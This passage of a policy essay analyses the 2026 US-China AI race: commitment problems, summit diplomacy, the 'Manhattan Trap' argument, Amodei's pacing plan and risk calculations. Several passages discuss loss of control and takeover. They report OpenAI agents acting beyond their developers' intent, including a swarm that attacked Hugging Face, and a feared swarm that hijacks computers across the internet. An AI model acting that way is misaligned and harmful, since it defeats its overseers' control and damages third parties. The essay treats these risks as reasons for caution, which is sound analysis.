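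Gradual change would make promises easier to enforce in the signalling game. If domination is worth 10 and arrives all at once, only a penalty of 10 can hold an aggressive state to its promise. If the same gain arrives in 20 steps worth 0.5 each, a penalty of 1 at every step is enough, and the rival can impose it because it still has bargaining power. But the rival has to notice each step and respond, and a government may let a small violation pass to avoid a crisis, as Abecassis's argument about salami slicing suggests.

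Uneven progress in AI helps less than gradual progress, because an uneven advance could still be decisive if it came in a field that opened up the others, such as AI research, or in one that removed a rival's protection, such as submarine detection. Mazarr's view of the pace of progress is a judgement, and estimates of the returns to research are too disputed to settle whether it is correct. His proposals for intelligence and resilience would be useful whether or not he is right. A promise not to attack is riskier, because a state that expected a sudden change would be giving up one of its few ways to stop it.

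### Diplomacy in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the September visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also reportedly agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). This could help if, for example, an American system accidentally broke into a Chinese laboratory and Washington needed to explain it quickly.

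The US and Chinese governments describe the technology differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's official account of the November meeting still used the term "artificial intelligence".

On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China dialogue on AI had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent had earlier met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng to arrange for the two sides to notify each other of threats from AI, Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported. Notifying a rival of a dangerous incident is much easier than letting it inspect a data centre, and regular contact could help officials judge each other's intentions.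 Patell and Guest think continuing diplomacy helps with the type shift problem for this reason, though they regard private assurances as "cheap talk" because a state gives up nothing by making them.

When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi repeated his call for human control of AI. The Chinese statement also promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

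Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because it might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and noted that nobody had said what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. On the same trip, Trump agreed with Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

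Bessent said that the leaders' unwritten agreement on human involvement in military decisions would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. His government therefore sees no conflict between talking to China and trying to stay ahead of it, and it has made no promise about how it would use its lead.

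Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. The rule shows why limits would be difficult to negotiate. Freezing both countries' computing power after such measures took effect would preserve an American advantage that China regards as unfair. China could instead hope to narrow the gap by waiting and building its own chips.

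The limited goodwill between the United States and China depends heavily on their two presidents. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that they expect to meet again in Miami in December and that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge."

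## When protecting citizens would require supremacy

Promises and inspections cannot yet keep two AI rivals at parity, so a government that follows the security-only standard has to consider whether its citizens need a lasting lead to be safe. The answer depends on how much power AI can give a state, how quickly a lead turns into that power, and how much the attempt to get ahead would harm the state's own citizens.

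### If no decisive advantage is within reach

If no lead in AI, however long, would let a state disarm or subjugate a nuclear-armed rival, a government could let others be ahead. It would need nuclear forces that can survive an attack, networks that can withstand the rival's hackers, and enough food, power and medicine to resist an embargo, but it could have all of these without the world's best model.

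Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what it means to lead in AI. He lists a dozen kinds of lead, including benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics and the ability to use AI in existing institutions, and points out that different countries may lead in different ones. Security depends on a specific gap. In his example, Chinese AI can attack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems cannot detect the attacks, counter them or recover. A government in that position would be failing its citizens even if American models topped every leaderboard. If its systems could do all three, it could protect them even if American AI ranked second.

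If the United States cannot reach a decisive advantage, racing for one would add little safety and might reduce it. Mateusz considers two possible outcomes. China might respond with its own programme, leading to a new Cold War with proxy wars, shows of force and AI-enhanced weapons on both sides. Alternatively, the United States might become strong enough to win a war against China and its partners, though with sizable losses, and still be unable to dictate terms. American diplomats would have a better bargaining position, but a security-only government doesn't owe its citizens that.

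The evidence on disarming strikes suggests that the United States and China are roughly in this situation today, but neither government can count on it lasting.

### If gaps open slowly

A decisive advantage might instead be possible, but only for a state whose AI is far better than its rival's, and only after years of progress. To protect its citizens, a government would then have to keep its AI close enough to its rivals' that none of them could disarm or subjugate the country.

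Suppose a rival could disarm a state only with AI four times as capable as that state's own. A fourfold gap is two doublings, so if capability doubles every D months, the state is safe while it lags by less than 2D months. That limit is two years if capability doubles once a year, eight months if it doubles every four months, and two months if it doubles every month. China's average lag of about seven months would be safe as long as capability took more than three and a half months to double. Nobody knows the real multiple, which probably differs from one weapon to another.

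Staying close to a rival in AI capability is a weaker goal than supremacy, and both states can achieve it. Neither has to fall behind for the other to be safe, so a state that aims only to stay close gives its rival less reason to race or attack.

A follower may need to learn from the leader to stay within the limit. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China, now six to seven months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. If capability doubled every four months, China would be inside the eight-month limit now but far outside it without American models and methods to learn from. The United States could make China much less secure by blocking distillation and theft, without advancing any faster.

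A leading country can lose more than its lead before its citizens are in danger. If it is seven months ahead and could safely be eight months behind, it can lose 15 months relative to its rival.

### If a short lead could become decisive

As AI progress speeds up, the distance a state can safely fall behind its rival shrinks, and at some speed no state can rely on staying within it. If no threat or agreement could stop the rival either, somebody would gain a decisive advantage. A government could then protect its citizens from domination by gaining that advantage first or by making sure nobody does.

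The two ways to protect citizens are therefore supremacy and a halt that covers every state. The halt is better for everyone's citizens if it is available, because any state could lose a race. But a government that halts alone, without being able to bind its rival, probably lets the rival win.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might reason. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of it, with disastrous results. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end in either the same disaster or Chinese dominance. If the government regards these outcomes as equally bad, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%.

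The answer changes if extinction is much worse than foreign rule. Suppose China would be just as likely to lose control. If extinction is x times as bad as domination, building has an expected harm of 0.1x. Holding back has an expected harm of 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.1x), which is 0.18 + 0.02x. Building is worse if x is greater than 2.25. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme version of this position when he considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

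The rival's 20% is also hard to estimate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is. They cite a 2025 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found no support in Chinese rhetoric or investment for the view that China was racing to AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that American technology companies have promoted the idea of a race for years, partly to head off regulation. Some of these companies surely believe there is a race, but a government should not base its estimate of the rival on claims from companies that profit when that estimate is high.

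### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman's example leaves out what China does while the United States is building. Their main argument, which they call the Manhattan Trap after the American project to build the atomic bomb, is that a race for superintelligence is self-defeating. They grant the two assumptions behind the race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean. Without the first assumption, a state could tolerate losing the race, and without the second, it would have little reason to expect its rival to race. They argue that the same assumptions imply three dangers that a state would have to survive to win.

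The first is war, because a rival that understood the stakes might attack the project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this and reject them all:

- The rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The project might stay secret, but its data centres, energy use and supply chains would probably give it away.
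- The rival might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a contest so close that nobody had time for safety.

Spying makes the problem worse, because the leader gains little from racing if its rival can steal the research, and a rival that cannot steal it has more reason to attack. Strict security would also concentrate the project in a few places, where a single strike could do more damage. In a war game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed about such a race, the states that were behind regularly went to war.

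The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but argue that if the case for racing is right, loss of control is both more likely and more harmful. An AI system that could overwhelm the armed forces of a great power could also overwhelm the state that built it. To provide a decisive advantage, it would have to outclass every other AI system as well as every army, which suggests a very rapid jump in capability. Methods that controlled earlier systems might then fail, with little time to develop new ones.

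Racing also weakens AI safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much of this research tests whether a system is dangerous, and such tests are useful only to a developer that is free to stop. If a race doubled the speed of progress, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaced it. An intelligence explosion might therefore leave no state with a decisive advantage, because no human would control the winning system.

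There is already some evidence that developers struggle to control their AI agents. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents acted in ways it did not intend. These incidents did limited damage, so they don't show that a catastrophe is likely, but they happened at a leading company that was trying to prevent them.

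Even if a state avoided war and kept control of its AI, its citizens could lose their freedom. The few people in charge of a superintelligent system, whether they ran a company, a government project or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligent system would likewise need to obey moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions. Working out those principles takes time and public debate, and a race would allow little of either. Kumari reports in *AI slow down* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI has named both loss of control and excessive power in the hands of one person or company as major risks.

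The security-only standard strictly concerns foreign attack and coercion, but the reason for it also applies to domestic dictatorship. People should not live at the mercy of a power they cannot resist, and it makes little difference to them whether that power is foreign or domestic. A government that protected its citizens from foreign rule by creating an unaccountable ruler at home would not have made them safe.

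Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from restraint and 1 + p from racing, so restraint is better if p is above 1/9. Even very imperfect verification could therefore be enough to make restraint the better choice.

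That result depends on how little a state gains by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign each state a payoff of 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on these figures it is never worse than restraint and is better whenever the rival might race. Their case for restraint therefore also needs their claim that a state that holds back makes its rival more likely to do the same. If the rival would hold back 20% of the time against a racing state, it would have to do so more than about 47% of the time against a restrained one for restraint to be the better choice. They intend the figures only to rank the outcomes, so the exact percentage means little.

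### Answers to the Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman treat a rival that doesn't understand superintelligence as harmless, because it has no reason to race. This is the weakest step in their argument, since a state could gain a decisive advantage without aiming for one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to help build its successors. Companies have commercial reasons to keep using AI this way. If a Chinese company went through an intelligence explosion while trying to build a better product, the Chinese government could acquire an enormous lead it had never planned. The United States would then have had good reason to stay ahead, even if China had no motive to attack it, at least until Beijing understood what was happening.

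The same development makes an agreement harder. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI, which would let states ban one without giving up the other. But if recursive self-improvement takes place inside companies that also sell AI to the public, the dangerous project and the ordinary one may use the same staff and data centres.

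In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead reduces the dangers of a race because the leading country can use some of that lead to make its systems safe, while closely matched countries cannot. The leader could also use its strength to offer its rivals a settlement in which it respected their sovereignty and shared the benefits of AI. He hopes that the American constitution would keep the resulting power in check. Katzke and Futerman reply that constitutional checks work because no branch of government can overpower the others, which would no longer be true if one branch controlled superintelligence.

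A comfortable lead would help a state avoid losing control of its AI, but it would not remove the danger of war while the state was building that lead. The state would be asking its rival to wait until the rival was helpless and then trust the state's offer, which is the commitment problem again.

### Amodei's case for a lead that allows a slowdown

Amodei's essay of September 2026 is the most developed version of the argument that a lead improves safety. He had earlier told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" to worry that China would jump ahead if American legislation slowed American companies. He now wants companies to slow down anyway. He cites the acceleration of AI research and the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.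 He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time well.

His plan has three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic has committed to do.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with help from their governments.
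- Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The lead matters because it limits how far democracies can slow down without China's agreement. Bauschard quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if the projects avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei therefore also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft and unauthorised distillation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

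A seven-month lead is not long enough by itself for a slowdown of one or two years. Anthropic, Amodei's company, thinks the lead could be longer. It contrasts a commanding democratic lead by 2028 with a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" contest, and The Decoder reports that the company expects tighter controls on chips and distillation to produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would be long enough if the controls work and China does no more than complain about them.

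Slowing down may also reduce the American lead less than it seems. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would lose some of their momentum if American ones slowed, because they follow closely behind. For example, if distillation and similar methods give China about six months of progress and American companies hold new models back for an extra six months, the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the lead, but ChinaTalk thinks they probably would not eliminate it.

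Parrack reaches a similar conclusion by comparing computing power. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. This might make the American laboratory's research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so it could match the Chinese laboratory's pace using under 30% of its computing power and put the rest toward safety, security or serving customers. These estimates are uncertain. ChinaTalk reports an estimate of 16 to 1 for the top laboratories, and Parrack's advantage would shrink if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. Either estimate would still give the United States some room to slow down.

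Parrack also warns that a lead is "functionally illusory" if a rival can steal it overnight, and he thinks a slower pace would give American laboratories time to improve their security. This is a good reason to slow down even for someone who cares only about the contest with China.

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He wants democracies to have enough AI to deter aggression and defend themselves, which is close to the security-only standard. But he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A better model does not produce drones without minerals, factories, engineers and organised military units, and a small advantage in models may disappear with the next release. This objection is convincing for a lead of a few months at the present pace. It is weaker if a short lead could become very large, the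 possibility that worries Amodei most.

Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei warning that AI may escape human control while seeming to assume that China's AI would obey the Chinese government. This is less of a contradiction than it appears, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities. The claim that American companies are carefully preventing the risks is questionable, because Amodei himself says that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

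His most serious criticism is that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or attack the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. A lead that gives American engineers time to make AI safe could therefore increase the risk of war. Amodei's case would be stronger if the United States needed only to avoid falling dangerously behind. In the slow case above, it could lose its lead and even fall somewhat behind without endangering its citizens.

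### A break-even calculation

All of these arguments depend on whether a bid for supremacy removes more danger than it adds. As an illustration, suppose a rival has a 10% chance of dominating a state that does not race. Racing cuts this to 4%, but adds a 5% chance of war and a 3% chance that humans lose control of AI. If these disasters are equally bad and only one of them can happen, racing raises citizens' total risk from 10% to 12%, even though it more than halves the risk of domination.

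Racing saves six percentage points and costs eight, so a change of more than two points in any one estimate reverses the result.

| Estimate | In the example | Racing is safer if the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Domination by a rival without racing | 10% | above 12% |
| Domination by a rival despite racing | 4% | below 2% |
| War that racing would add | 5% | below 3% |
| Loss of control that racing would add | 3% | below 1% |

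Expert estimates of these risks differ by far more than two percentage points. Someone who accepts RAND's view that a preventive war is unlikely might put the added risk of war at 1%, which makes the total 8% and favours racing. Someone who accepts the 15% risk of losing control that Roussel and colleagues took from surveys would get a total of 24%. The example shows that a high risk of domination by a rival is not enough to justify a race, though it cannot settle the question.

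The estimates are also linked, as Katzke and Futerman's argument implies. Suppose a government becomes twice as confident that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Its risk of domination without racing rises to 20%. But if its rival has reached the same conclusion, an attack is more likely too, and a faster jump in capability makes loss of control more likely. If every figure doubles, the total risk is 24% with racing and 20% without. Greater fear of the rival therefore never makes racing worthwhile if all the risks rise in proportion. The government would need a reason to think that the danger from its rival has grown faster than the dangers of the race, such as evidence that the rival is close to a breakthrough and does not expect an American one.

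The disasters may not be equally bad. With the other figures unchanged, racing is safer if war would be less than 60% as bad as domination. A limited strike on data centres would probably meet that condition, but a nuclear war would not. If losing control meant extinction and were twice as bad as domination, racing would be as bad as a 15% risk of domination. A 2% risk that racing would lead to dictatorship at home would add another two percentage points.

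A defender of racing can object that some of these dangers exist whatever the state does. If the rival is racing anyway, it may lose control of its own AI, and another racer adds only a little to that risk. This is fair, so the calculation should include only the risk that the state's own racing adds. If two-thirds of the 3% would exist anyway, racing adds one point instead of three. The other two points count toward both options, so the total is 12% whether or not the state races.

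The calculation also compares racing only with doing nothing about the rival, which few critics of racing recommend. Suppose a state instead secures its laboratories, hides its missile launchers better and stays close to the leader. If this cuts the risk of domination to 6% and adds a 1% risk of war, its citizens face a total risk of 7%. To do better, racing would have to remove more than five of the 12 percentage points of risk in the original example.

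### If the rival reasons the same way

The argument for racing justifies racing by China as much as by the United States, and Chinese state media already describe American policy as a bid for dominance. The Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

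Governments have special duties to their own citizens, so an American official and a Chinese official can each be obliged to seek supremacy even though only one state can achieve it. Similarly, opposing lawyers in a trial each have a duty to try to win for their own client, and the conflict between those duties does not make either one a mistake.

A principle can be consistent and still work badly when everyone follows it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit called a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if everyone achieves the aims it gives them less well when all successfully follow it than when nobody does. In one of his examples, each parent can save either their own child from a small harm or someone else's child from a larger one. If all the parents put their own child first, every child suffers the larger harm.

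The next table applies this idea to two racing states. Its figures, again invented, show the total risk to one state's citizens from domination, war and loss of control. The other state's citizens face the same risks when the roles are reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 5% | 20% |
| State races | 4% | 15% |

Whatever the rival does, a state's citizens are safer if their government races. Both governments therefore race, as their duty to protect their own citizens seems to require, and this triples the risk to both populations, from 5% to 15%.

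Parfit did not think this was a problem for a theory of self-interest. Such a theory tells each person what is best for that person, and it can be right even if everyone would be better off if nobody followed it. But he held that a moral theory should also work as a code for people acting together, so a self-defeating one needs revision. The duty to protect one's compatriots is a moral duty, and if revised in Parfit's way, it would direct both governments to do whatever would protect each people best if both did it, which here means holding back.

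This does not oblige a government to hold back alone. If it held back while the rival raced, its citizens would face a 20% risk, rather than 15% if both raced, and the rival's citizens would gain most of the benefit. But the government does owe its citizens a serious attempt to get the rival to hold back too, for example by offering inspections or limits that both sides could check. A government that raced without trying this would be accepting a 15% risk to its citizens when 5% might have been possible.

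Some advocates of an American lead would reject the symmetry, arguing that a democracy would use a decisive advantage better than an authoritarian state would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish this moral case for racing from the case based on national self-interest. A Chinese official who owes protection only to Chinese citizens has no reason to accept the moral case. It also requires the winner to remain a democracy, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that it would after a fast and secret race.

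The conflict disappears if racing while the rival holds back is dangerous enough. Suppose the rival might attack a state that races ahead, so that the risk to that state's citizens is 8% instead of 4%. Each government would then protect its own citizens best by holding back, provided it thought the other was at least 63% likely to do the same.
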